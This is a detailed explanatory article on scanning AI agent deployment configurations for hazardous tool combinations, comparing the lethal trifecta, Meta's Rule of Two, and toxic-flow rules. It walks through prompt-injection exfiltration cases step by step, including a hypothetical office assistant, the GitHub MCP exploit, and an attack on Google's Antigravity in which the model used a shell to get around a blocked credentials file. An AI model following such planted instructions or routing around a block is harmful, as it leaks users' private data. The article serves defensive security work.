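# Checking AI Agent Configurations for Dangerous Combinations of Capabilities Before Deployment

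## What an agent's deployment configuration says before the agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function the model may call, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending an email. Whoever sets the agent up chooses its tools, supplies passwords and access tokens, and decides which actions need a person's approval. These choices make up the agent's deployment configuration, and most of them are written down before the agent runs.

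Some configurations are dangerous even though each tool in them is harmless alone. Suppose an agent reads text from strangers, can open private files and can send messages. A stranger can then write instructions into the text, and if the model follows them, it can send private data to someone who should not have it. Security engineers call this exfiltration. Programs that look for such combinations before deployment use methods from older tools for checking code and cloud permissions. How much they can find depends first on what the configuration contains.

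### Tools, servers and skills

The model only produces text. The application around it, called the host, sends it the user's request and a description of each available tool. When the model outputs a tool's name and arguments, the host runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. No code fixes the order of the tool calls. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that nobody can determine the sequence beforehand, and that this is what makes agents useful, because an agent that runs into an error should try another route.

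Many hosts get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A host either starts the server as a separate process on the user's machine or connects to it over the network. The host then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs.

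A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, `SKILL.md`, and optional scripts, reference documents and templates. A skill can change what an agent does with the tools it already has.

### A configuration with three tools

An office assistant with three tools, web fetch, read file and send mail, might have a configuration like the one below. The format is invented, but real configurations have much the same fields.

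```yaml
agent: office-assistant
schedule: weekdays at 08:00
task: Compare suppliers' web prices with our price list and mail Dana the changes.
servers:
  web:
    command: web-server
    network: any host
    tools: [web_fetch]
  files:
    command: file-server
    args: [/home/dana/documents]
    tools: [read_file]
  mail:
    command: mail-server
    env:
      MAIL_TOKEN: ${MAIL_TOKEN}
    tools: [send_mail]
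approval:
  web_fetch: automatic
  read_file: automatic
  send_mail: automatic
```

The task needs all three tools, so nothing in the file looks out of place.

| Part of the configuration | In the office assistant | What the file leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers and launch arguments | Three commands, one with a folder as argument | Which version of each server starts |
| Environment variables and tokens | `MAIL_TOKEN` | What the token permits |
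| File and network permissions | One folder, any web host | What the operating system and the firewall allow |
| Approval settings | Automatic for every tool | Rules in other files, and approvals that users add later |
| Schedules and triggers | Weekdays at 08:00 | Who can change the pages that the agent reads on each run |

An agent's configuration can be hard to find because applications store it in different places and under different file names. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. Of these, 85.2% keep the server list in a file, typically with each server's launch command, arguments and environment variables. The most common file name, `mcp.json`, accounted for only 30.7% of those. The other 14.8% of applications kept the list solely in a database, where a program that reads configuration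 files will not find it. Scanner developers have to support each file format separately, and the scanner in *Agent Audit* (2026) parses nine.

If a launch command names a server package without a version, the same command can start different code after the package is updated. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that contain assembled agent setups. Of the 1,063 with MCP configuration, 24.5% named a package this way.

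In the example, the argument `/home/dana/documents` limits file access only if the file server's own code enforces it or something on the machine confines the server. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that the protocol leaves enforcement to them. Otherwise, a locally launched server runs with the file permissions of the machine it runs on. An approval prompt does not enforce the limit either, because it shows the arguments of the call, and the process may open other files.

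Approval settings vary considerably. Only 37.2% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied wait for a person's approval before a tool runs. Some rules are specific. For example, the sample settings that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code, its coding agent, allow a project's test commands and forbid reading `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Claude Code reads settings from four files, and an organisation can add more from an administrator's console. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code merges the lists of permitted actions from all of these, so a scanner that reads only the project's shared file will miss a permission in the user's personal one. When a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code also writes a new permission into a local file, so a month after someone checks the agent, it may be allowed to do much more.

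Running an agent on a schedule makes this worse, since nobody may be at the screen to approve its actions. Schedules are also hard to give up. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar each day from an inbox, among the main benefits of agents.

### Permissions fixed outside the file

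The example contains only the mail token's name, and the mail service determines what the token permits. Under OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on someone's account, the user grants scopes such as "read mail" or "send mail", and the service records them. Cloud roles work similarly. The provider stores a list of actions that a program's identity may perform, and the agent's configuration contains at most the role's name.

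The list of tools may also be on a server rather than in the configuration. The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) allows a server to change its list over time and to return different tools depending on the scopes of the caller's credentials. An engineer who queries a remote server with an administrator's token may therefore get a different list than the agent will.

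Settings outside an agent's own file sometimes make the agent safer than the file suggests. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, gives the example of GitHub's setup for automated agent workflows. In this setup, the MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions performs all writes, and a gateway controls which tools an agent can see. A scanner that reads only the agent's file could report a danger that the gateway has already removed.

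Kapner and colleagues distinguish three layers of evidence: whether a file contains a declaration, what that declaration means in a documented client, and whether an actual deployment uses it. They scanned files for the first, relied on documentation for the second, and did not measure the third. A declaration's meaning can change even when the file does not. Until version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, for example, the setting `bypassPermissions`, which skips permission prompts, took effect from any settings file. Since then, the program has ignored it in a project's files.

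### How a web page can send out a file

Prompt injection is text in content the agent reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Models are vulnerable to it because they take in the user's instructions and material from web pages, emails and tool results in the same way, although these sources deserve different levels of trust. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes how all of this text enters the model as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes) and passes through the same layers.

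Databases had a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into, say, a form field. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place to put an equivalent barrier. A model predicts the next token from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can mark outside text with delimiters and labels, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

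Training has made indirect prompt injection harder but hasn't stopped it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no trace in the agent's final answer. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would, and the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Still, even a 0.5% success rate is a concern if an attacker can plant text in many places.

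With the office assistant, an attack could go as follows:

1. Someone adds a passage to a supplier's page, in white letters on a white background. It is addressed to AI assistants and claims that price data is valid only after the reader mails a certain contract to a certain address.
2. At 08:00 the assistant starts and calls `web_fetch`. The page's text, hidden passage included, joins the model's input.
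3. The model produces a call to `read_file` for the contract. The file is in the permitted folder, so the server returns it.
4. The model produces a call to `send_mail` with the contract as the body and the attacker's address as recipient. The token is valid and approval is automatic.
5. The model finishes the price comparison, and Dana receives the summary she expected.

Each server has done its normal job. The attack may well fail at the third step, because the model may ignore the passage. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are separate events. The configuration gives no information about either, but it does show that if the model follows the passage, no setting in the file prevents the contract from reaching the attacker.

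### The GitHub MCP exploit

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs published a working attack of this kind in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The attack involves the official MCP server of the code-hosting service GitHub, which lets an agent read a user's repositories, read the issues (bug reports and requests) that people file on them, and open pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

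The researchers used a demonstration GitHub account with several private repositories and one public repository for a simple Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue on a public repository. In the issue the researchers filed, they praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and suggested reading the README files of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues.

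The agent fetched the issues, including the planted one. It then read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public repository, revealing the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

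The GitHub MCP server reached the private repositories because it works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reported. Nobody had tampered with the server, and its code had no bug for GitHub to patch. In his commentary *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison classed the attack as a case of the "lethal trifecta", in which a single agent has access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

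This was a demonstration by Invariant Labs, which was selling products against such attacks. The attack needed only ordinary features, though, and it is a problem for anyone who checks configurations. The file would have shown one server and one token. That single entry gave the agent the same capabilities as the office assistant's three tools, with issues in place of web pages, private repositories in place of local files, and pull requests in place of email. A rule that looks for dangerous pairs of servers would have missed it because there was only one server. The file also would not have shown which repositories the token could open or which of them were public, because that information was stored at GitHub.

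Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, which a check before deployment could verify if it can read the token's scope. It also suggested a rule allowing one repository per session. This rule compares repository names in successive tool calls, so it works only while the agent is running. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. That scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to emigrate, because they are not credentials.

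### Terms for checking in advance

Static analysis examines a program or its settings without running it. A linter is a static analysis tool that compares files with a list of rules and reports each match as a finding. Errico and colleagues observe that static analysis of conventional software assumes that source code determines behaviour. An agent's configuration, however, determines only which behaviour is possible. When Invariant Labs (2025) introduced a method called toxic flow analysis, it reasoned that an analyst has to consider every subset of an agent's tools because the agent may use any combination of them at run time. Three tools have 2³ = 8 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so a practical check has to group tools by what they can do.

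A source is the point where secret or untrusted data enters a system, and a sink is the point where it could do harm. In the office assistant, `web_fetch` is a source of untrusted text, `read_file` is a source of private data, and `send_mail` is a sink for both.

Two numbers describe how well a scanner works. Precision is the share of its findings that are right, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds:

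precision = correct findings / all findings

recall = correct findings / all real problems

False positives, which are findings that mark no real problem, lower precision, while missed hazards lower recall. Majeed and colleagues built a classifier to identify MCP applications on GitHub and tested it on 68 hand-labelled repositories, 21 of which were such applications. It had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.905, which means it selected 19 of the 21 applications and no other repositories.

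Recall is harder to measure because someone has to search the configurations in which the scanner reported nothing. Kapner and colleagues did not do this for their 2,660 configurations, so their scanner's recall is unknown.

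## Which combinations of capabilities count as hazardous

Scanners label each tool by what it can do, and three labels recur in most published rules. A tool is labeled "untrusted input" if it can bring strangers' text into the model's input, "private data" if it can read something confidential, and "outbound channel" if it can pass information to someone outside. A tool may have several labels or none.

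### Rules as sets of labels

A combination rule is a set of labels, F, that an agent must not hold all together. The agent's labels are those of all its tools combined:

labels(agent) = labels(tool 1) ∪ labels(tool 2) ∪ … ∪ labels(tool n)

An agent violates the rule if F ⊆ labels(agent), which means that each label in F belongs to at least one of the agent's tools. The labels can come from several tools or all from one.

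Suppose the office assistant starts with only `read_file` and `send_mail`. These tools give it the labels for private data and an outbound channel, so a rule that forbids having all three labels together isn't violated. Adding `web_fetch` adds the missing label and violates the rule. Adding another tool, such as an injection detector, can't fix the violation, because new tools only add labels and the agent would still have all three. The engineer has to remove a tool or restrict one until it loses a label, for example by making the mail server refuse every recipient except Dana.

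If the complete agent passes the rule, every subset of its tools also passes, so one comparison is enough.

Tools that each pass a safety check alone may fail it together. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that if a pair of skills is safe, each skill is safe, but that two safe skills do not always make a safe pair. A reviewer who examines each skill separately cannot find the dangerous combinations, because they exist only once someone installs both skills. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) similarly proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it when they combine their capabilities. Its counterexample is deliberately small, with only three capabilities, but it shows that approving components one by one does not formally guarantee that the system built from them is safe.

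Forbidden patterns with fewer labels match more agents. If one pattern includes all the labels in another, every agent that matches the longer pattern also matches the shorter one. SkillReact, the checker in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), has ten forbidden patterns, and the one with three labels adds no new findings because it contains a shorter pattern.

### The trifecta, the Rule of Two and toxic flows

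The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three labels above. He counts any tool that makes a web request as an outbound channel, even if it only loads an image, along with any link the user might click. By that standard `web_fetch` is an outbound channel too, since the model can write the contract's text into the address it requests. The office assistant would therefore still be in violation without `send_mail`.

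Willison listed more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. But vendors can do this only in their own products, so he advised people who mix tools from different sources to avoid the combination entirely.

Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule with broader categories. The three properties are (A) untrusted input, (B) access to private data or sensitive systems, and (C) the ability to communicate externally or change state, such as by deleting a file or booking a flight. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text available to the model. An agent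 that needs all three properties in one session must not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

The session limit is hard to check before deployment because a configuration lists the agent's tools but rarely the sessions in which it will use them. A scanner therefore has to assume that one session may use them all unless a setting separates them. Meta also permits some changes within a session. For example, an agent can start with open web access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Over the whole session this agent has had all three properties, but never in an order that lets an attack run from A through B to C. A rule that checks only which properties occur in a session would still flag it, because the rule doesn't account for their order.

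Invariant Labs makes a scanner, mcp-scan, that applies rules of this kind to installed agents. Its *Issue Code Reference* defines two "toxic flows", which are combinations of tools that are harmless individually but dangerous together. TF001, the data leak flow, requires an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a "public sink" tool, which correspond to the three parts of the trifecta. TF002, the destructive flow, requires only an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool, one that can do irreversible harm such as deleting a file or sending money.

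| Rule | Forbidden together | Applies to | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Untrusted input, private data, outbound channel | One agent | None |
| Rule of Two | Untrusted input; private data or a sensitive system; outbound channel or power to change state | One session | Supervision |
| TF001 | Untrusted input, private data, outbound channel | Tools that the scanner finds | Tools that the user has whitelisted |
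| TF002 | Untrusted input, destructive tool | Tools that the scanner finds | Tools that the user has whitelisted |

The two codes belong to older versions of the scanner, which Snyk, the parent company of Invariant Labs, now develops as Agent Scan. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026), a review of a May 2026 version, lists toxic flows under codes W015 to W020. From version 0.6, the scanner outputs scored risk indicators instead of issue codes, according to the copy of its documentation in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*. That documentation also advises against building production workflows around particular codes or risk names, so an organisation that wants a stable rule should write down the forbidden set of capabilities instead.

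### Four hard cases

The rules agree on the office assistant, apart from TF002, because it has no destructive tool. They differ more on the agents below.

| Agent | Trifecta and TF001 | Rule of Two | TF002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and sends mail with one tool | Violation | Violation unless supervised | Violation if the tool can also delete mail |
| Has an unrestricted shell | Violation | Violation unless supervised | Violation |
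| Only reads a private inbox | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Reads web pages and deletes files, but holds no secrets | No violation | Depends on whether the files matter | Violation |

A mail tool that can both read and send carries all three labels, like the GitHub server, because anyone can send mail to the inbox, the inbox is private, and the tool can forward the messages. The union of labels in the definition above covers this case, and Invariant Labs also notes that one tool may play all three roles in TF001.

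Meta's main example, Email-Bot, is an assistant of this kind and has three ways to comply. It can process mail only from trustworthy senders, or it can run without sensitive data, as in a test environment. The third way is to keep full access to the inbox but send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This last option probably suits most users best, but data can still leak through mail to a trusted recipient. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images from external websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files.

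A shell is a tool that runs any command on a machine. With ordinary network access it can fetch a web page, read a file, upload that file and delete the original, so it violates every rule in the table by itself. It can also bypass restrictions on other tools. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding application, using instructions hidden in one-pixel type on a web page. Antigravity's file-reading tools were blocked from opening the `.env` file that held the cloud credentials. The model, Gemini, used the shell to print the file instead, and a browser tool then sent the credentials to a site on Antigravity's list of permitted domains. Restricting `read_file` therefore removes the private-data label from an agent only if no shell can reach the same files. A shell in a container without secrets or network access is much less of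 a problem, even though the tool has the same name.

A private inbox is hard to label because its messages are both confidential and untrusted. Filtering by sender would require telling spam from private mail, and a commentary on Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two*, published under the same title, raises the question of how to do that. The safest choice for a checker is to label the tool that reads the inbox as both private data and untrusted content, and to treat any outbound channel as the third capability that completes the dangerous combination. Company databases need the same two labels if outsiders can add to them. In an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce that Willison reports, the malicious instructions arrived through a public web form that adds sales leads to the customer database. When an employee asked the agent about the new lead, it leaked the email addresses of other leads through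 an image link. An engineer who labelled that database only as "private data" would have missed that it also contained untrusted content.

An agent that reads web pages and deletes files has no secrets to leak, so the trifecta and TF001 don't apply. It can still delete important files if it follows an instruction on a web page. TF002 covers this case, but the Rule of Two can't be applied until someone decides whether the files count as sensitive.

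### Untrusted input with the power to change state

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) at first welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers more than data theft. In an update to the post, he objected that Meta's diagram marked each pair of properties as "safe", although an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

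Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can change things and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" in the diagram with "lower risk".

The reply mostly answers the objection. If the files matter, an agent that can delete them has both B and C, and reading a web page completes the forbidden set, so the Rule of Two and TF002 agree. But the Rule of Two's result then depends on whether the files are sensitive. A scanner can often detect from a tool's description that it deletes files, but not whether anyone would miss them. TF002 avoids that judgement by flagging every agent that can both read web pages and delete files, including one that only clears its own temporary folder.

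The commentary on Meta's post also questions whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory. Suppose an agent reads web pages and saves notes in one session, then opens private files and sends mail in the next. If the notes don't count, neither session appears to have more than two properties. But an instruction copied into the notes during the first session is still there in the second. A checker should therefore label stored notes as untrusted input if any session with untrusted input can write to them. Teams of agents that pass messages to each other have much the same problem.

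### The argument for forbidding combinations

The case for these rules rests on five premises:

1. A model may follow instructions in any text it reads, and no available defence reliably prevents this.
2. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can call any of its tools, in any order.
3. To steal data this way, an attacker needs a way to get instructions in, data worth stealing and a way to get it out.
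4. Ordinary software can withhold one of these three, whatever the model does.
5. The protection is worth more than the usefulness that the agent loses.

If all five are true, no agent should have all three labels without supervision. This holds even if attacks are unlikely, as long as nobody can rule them out and a successful one would do serious harm.

The evidence on model defences has changed over the past year. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. According to Willison, most of the defences let through more than 90% of these attacks, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. But in August 2026, Anthropic published a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code's auto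 mode, where software decides which actions may proceed without asking the user.

That result is much better than earlier models achieved, and it weakens the first premise for this product without removing it. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% at 95% confidence, and they came from only 72 scenarios. Willison also described an attack that he thought auto mode could hardly stop. The documentation of a software package includes an instruction for the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper uploads every file it can reach, though each command would look like normal development work.

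The main attraction of combination rules is the premise that ordinary software can enforce them. A firewall that blocks an address will block it no matter how persuasive the injected text is. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, likewise limits outbound requests and doesn't try to keep injections out of what the model reads.

A restricted tool can easily still have an outbound channel. Anthropic had allowed Claude's web-fetching tool to visit only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links in fetched pages. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to find the user's profile by following the links. Each link Claude followed revealed one more letter, and Paul obtained the user's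 name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. Before that change, a checker would have been wrong to treat the tool as having no outbound channel.

### If most useful agents break the rule

The premise about usefulness is the weakest of the five. An assistant that handles mail has to read strangers' messages and answer them, and a coding agent usually needs web documentation, a private codebase and a way to publish changes. If a rule flags nearly every useful agent, people will ignore it. Meta acknowledges that the rule will not fit some sought-after uses well, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

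Defenders of the rule can reply that many tasks need only a narrow version of each capability. The office assistant, for example, needs to mail only Dana. If the mail server accepts only plain text sent to her address, and the web server allows only fixed pages on the suppliers' sites, the agent can do its job without an outbound channel to a stranger. Meta's examples follow the same approach. Its travel assistant asks the user to confirm bookings and does not visit web addresses that the model has composed. Its research assistant can browse freely, but in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts. Its internal coding agent can change production systems but reads only material that has passed a filter that checks who wrote it. According to the commentary on Meta's post, this filter may not be easy to build, since most code changes carry no signature to prove who wrote them.

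When an agent needs all three capabilities, the Rule of Two depends on supervision, and human supervision can be poor. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, which suggests that an automated reviewer can be the better supervisor. A scanner that drops a finding whenever a configuration contains `approval: ask` is relying on human approval, the weaker safeguard in this test.

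The reply therefore works for agents whose recipients and websites someone can list in advance, but it is much less convincing for an assistant that has to answer mail from anyone. A violation is still useful information in that case, but the owner may reasonably accept the risk, ideally after limiting which private data the assistant can reach.

### Older rules of the same kind

Organisations restricted combinations of powers long before AI agents existed. Under separation of duty, an employee who requests a payment may not also approve it, although each power is harmless alone. The US standard for role-based access control, adopted in 2004, defines two forms of this separation. Static separation limits the roles a person may hold at all, as the trifecta does for an agent's capabilities. Dynamic separation limits the roles active in one session, as the Rule of Two does. The comparison is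 imperfect because two employees have to agree to commit fraud, whereas one injected text can mislead two agents if both read it.

Kirin, a security service for Android phones, is a closer precedent. William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel presented it in 2009 in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*. An Android installation package includes a file that lists the permissions the application requests. Kirin checked this file against nine rules before installation, without running the application or examining its code.

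Most of the nine rules forbid a combination of permissions. One forbids an application to read the phone's state, record audio and use the internet, since together these would allow it to eavesdrop on calls. Another forbids precise location, internet access and starting when the phone boots, which an application could use together to track the phone secretly. A third forbids both sending text messages and altering stored ones, because an application could then send messages and erase the traces. A few rules have a different form, such as one that forbids a single debugging permission.

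When the researchers ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular applications in Android's official store, its rules flagged ten. Five of these had functions dangerous enough that the researchers advised extreme caution before installing them. The other five had a reasonable need for the permissions, judging by their descriptions. About 97% passed, so rules of this form don't have to reject most useful software. The sample consisted of popular applications, not known malware, so the test doesn't show how much malware the rules would miss.

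Kirin's rules could be narrow because Android had dozens of specific permissions and enforced them. An application that did not request the audio permission could not record audio. An agent's tools have no comparable list of permissions, and a tool called `run_command` might have every label or almost none.

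## How a scanner decides what each tool can do

The rules in the previous section compare sets of labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. If a scanner doesn't label `send_mail` as an outbound channel, the office assistant may pass a rule it should fail. If the scanner gives that label to a calculator, it may report a leak in an agent that cannot send anything out.

A scanner can get its labels in four ways, and each tends to go wrong differently.

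| Basis for the label | What the scanner needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's declaration | Annotations supplied by the server | Missing, outdated or false declarations |
| Keywords | Names, descriptions or code | Misses unusual wording and matches harmless uses |
| A language model's reading of the description | Names, descriptions and expected inputs | Repeats any mistake in the description |
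| Analysis of the tool's code | Source code | Cannot follow remote services and some libraries |

### Declarations by the developer

An MCP server can attach annotations to the tools it offers. Since March 2025 the protocol has had four yes-or-no hints for this purpose, which a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing in its environment. The default is false.
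- `destructiveHint`: the tool's changes may destroy something and not merely add to it. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites. The default is true.

None of these hints shows whether a tool can read private data. In the office assistant, an honest developer would mark `web_fetch` and `send_mail` as open-world, which suggests untrusted input or an outbound channel. But `read_file` would get the same four values as a tool that looks up words in a built-in dictionary. A scanner therefore can't apply the trifecta rule using these hints alone.

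Many servers provide no annotations, and the defaults for missing annotations are cautious. A scanner that follows the defaults will treat an unannotated tool as both open-world and destructive, so that tool alone could violate TF002, the rule against combining untrusted content with a destructive tool. A scanner that ignores the defaults may treat a dangerous tool as harmless. In either case, the scanner needs another way to label the tool.

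A server can also mark a tool as read-only when the tool can delete files. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, client applications should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. When developers first discussed the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag that it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the specification calls the annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

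A scanner can accept these hints when they add a label, because a dishonest developer has little reason to admit that a tool is destructive. It should ignore a hint that would remove a label, unless the organisation trusts the server. Even an honest hint may not suit every deployment, because "external" can mean outside the company's network or just outside the user's machine.

In March 2026 the protocol had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity by GitHub and OpenAI. A commenter on Willison's newsletter had suggested the fields `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`, one for each part of the trifecta. An organisation that writes its own servers can put such labels in `_meta`, an existing field for custom information, and have its scanner read them without waiting for a new standard.

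### Keywords and code patterns

A keyword scanner, such as SkillReact's pattern matcher, searches tool names and descriptions for words such as "read", "fetch" and "send". It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and lets an engineer see which word caused a label. But developers describe the same action in many ways, so a keyword scanner can miss tools whose descriptions use other words.

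Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) chose ten outbound tools for their attack tests in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. A scanner that searches tool names for "send" and "post" would find only three of them: `send_mail`, `send-mail` and `slack_post_message`. Adding "create" would catch six more, including `create_issue` and `create_feishu_document`, but it would also match a tool that creates a folder on the user's own machine. All three words miss the tenth tool, `API-patch-block-children`, which writes to the note-taking service Notion.

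Patterns can also match code, such as calls that run a shell command. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain the same call. The first passes the agent's input to the command, the second replaces that input with fixed text, and the third passes the input on but checks it against a list of permitted commands. A pattern that matches only the call gives all three tools the same label.

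Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. For 41% of them, it also found evidence that an input could influence the operation, and for 13% it found a possible safeguard. The analyser may have missed some connections between inputs and operations, particularly in JavaScript and TypeScript, where its tracing is weaker than in Python, so the 41% doesn't measure precision. It does show that a scanner that stops at the matching call leaves open, for many operations, whether an input can influence them.

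### The MCP-SEC census

A language model can recognise that creating an issue on a public site sends text out, even if the tool's description never mentions sending. Zhao and colleagues used a model this way in MCP-SEC, a system for labelling and testing MCP tools.

The researchers collected 1,360 servers from two hosting platforms and one public list, including only those packaged to start with a single command. They started each server and requested its tool list, for a total of 12,230 tools. The model received the names, descriptions and expected inputs of all of a server's tools together. For each tool, it wrote a summary, its reasoning and any of three labels, which correspond to untrusted input, private data and outbound channel. Three people then reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

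| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Outbound channel | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

The reviewers judged about one in seven of the model's labels wrong, but the model missed only one in fifty of the labels they thought correct. That balance is sensible for a first pass because a person can remove a wrong label more easily than notice a missing one. The reviewers took 21 seconds per tool on average, so someone could check an agent with thirty tools in about ten minutes.

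Errors compound when a rule needs three labels. If each label came from a different tool and the errors were independent, all three would be right in about 60% of trifecta findings (0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811). Under the same assumptions, recall would be about 95%. Real agents often have several tools with the same label, so one wrong label may not change the result.

The reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning during their review, which may have influenced them and made the model look more accurate than it was. They also relied on the tools' descriptions, so the 85.5% measures how well the model interpreted those descriptions, not whether the tools worked as described.

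The description analysis had flagged 5,666 of the 12,230 tools as potentially risky, so Zhao and colleagues ran the flagged tools to see what they could do. For each capability of a tool, the researchers generated a prompt that named the tool, and a program typed it into a host application such as the code editor Cursor. Where they could, they planted fake secrets or web content they controlled. A tool passed the private-data test, for example, if it returned the planted secret or other sensitive data. A model examined the logs, and three people then checked its conclusions. The tests confirmed risky capabilities in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the 12,230.

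The researchers couldn't confirm the other 4,604 flagged tools, in some cases because they couldn't get the tool to work. Counting all of these as false positives would give a precision of 19%, which may be too low. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to obtain, for example because the service required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on databases, desktop applications or Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Several servers failed even when the researchers had set them up correctly.

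These failures probably didn't affect all labels equally. Mail, chat and project-management servers usually need an account, and they are also likely to handle private data or send messages. The 1,062 confirmed tools are best treated as a lower bound on the number with a usable capability, because the unconfirmed tools include some that weren't tested properly as well as some that were labeled wrongly.

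Among the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in untrusted text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two tools, and only two of the 1,360 servers, had all three capabilities. Checking servers one at a time would therefore almost never find this combination, although a user could easily create it by installing three servers.

### Ten tool chains

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether tools with the right labels could leak data together. They built ten chains, each with one tool for each label. Nine were random combinations of tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from a Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions in a web page or email and asked Cursor to read it, as an ordinary user might. Cursor ran with its default choice of model and without approval prompts.

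| Untrusted input from | Private data from | Data sent through | Leaks in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Local file | Gmail | 8 |
| Web page | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| Web page | Settings of a desktop tool | Notion page | 7 |
| Web page | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
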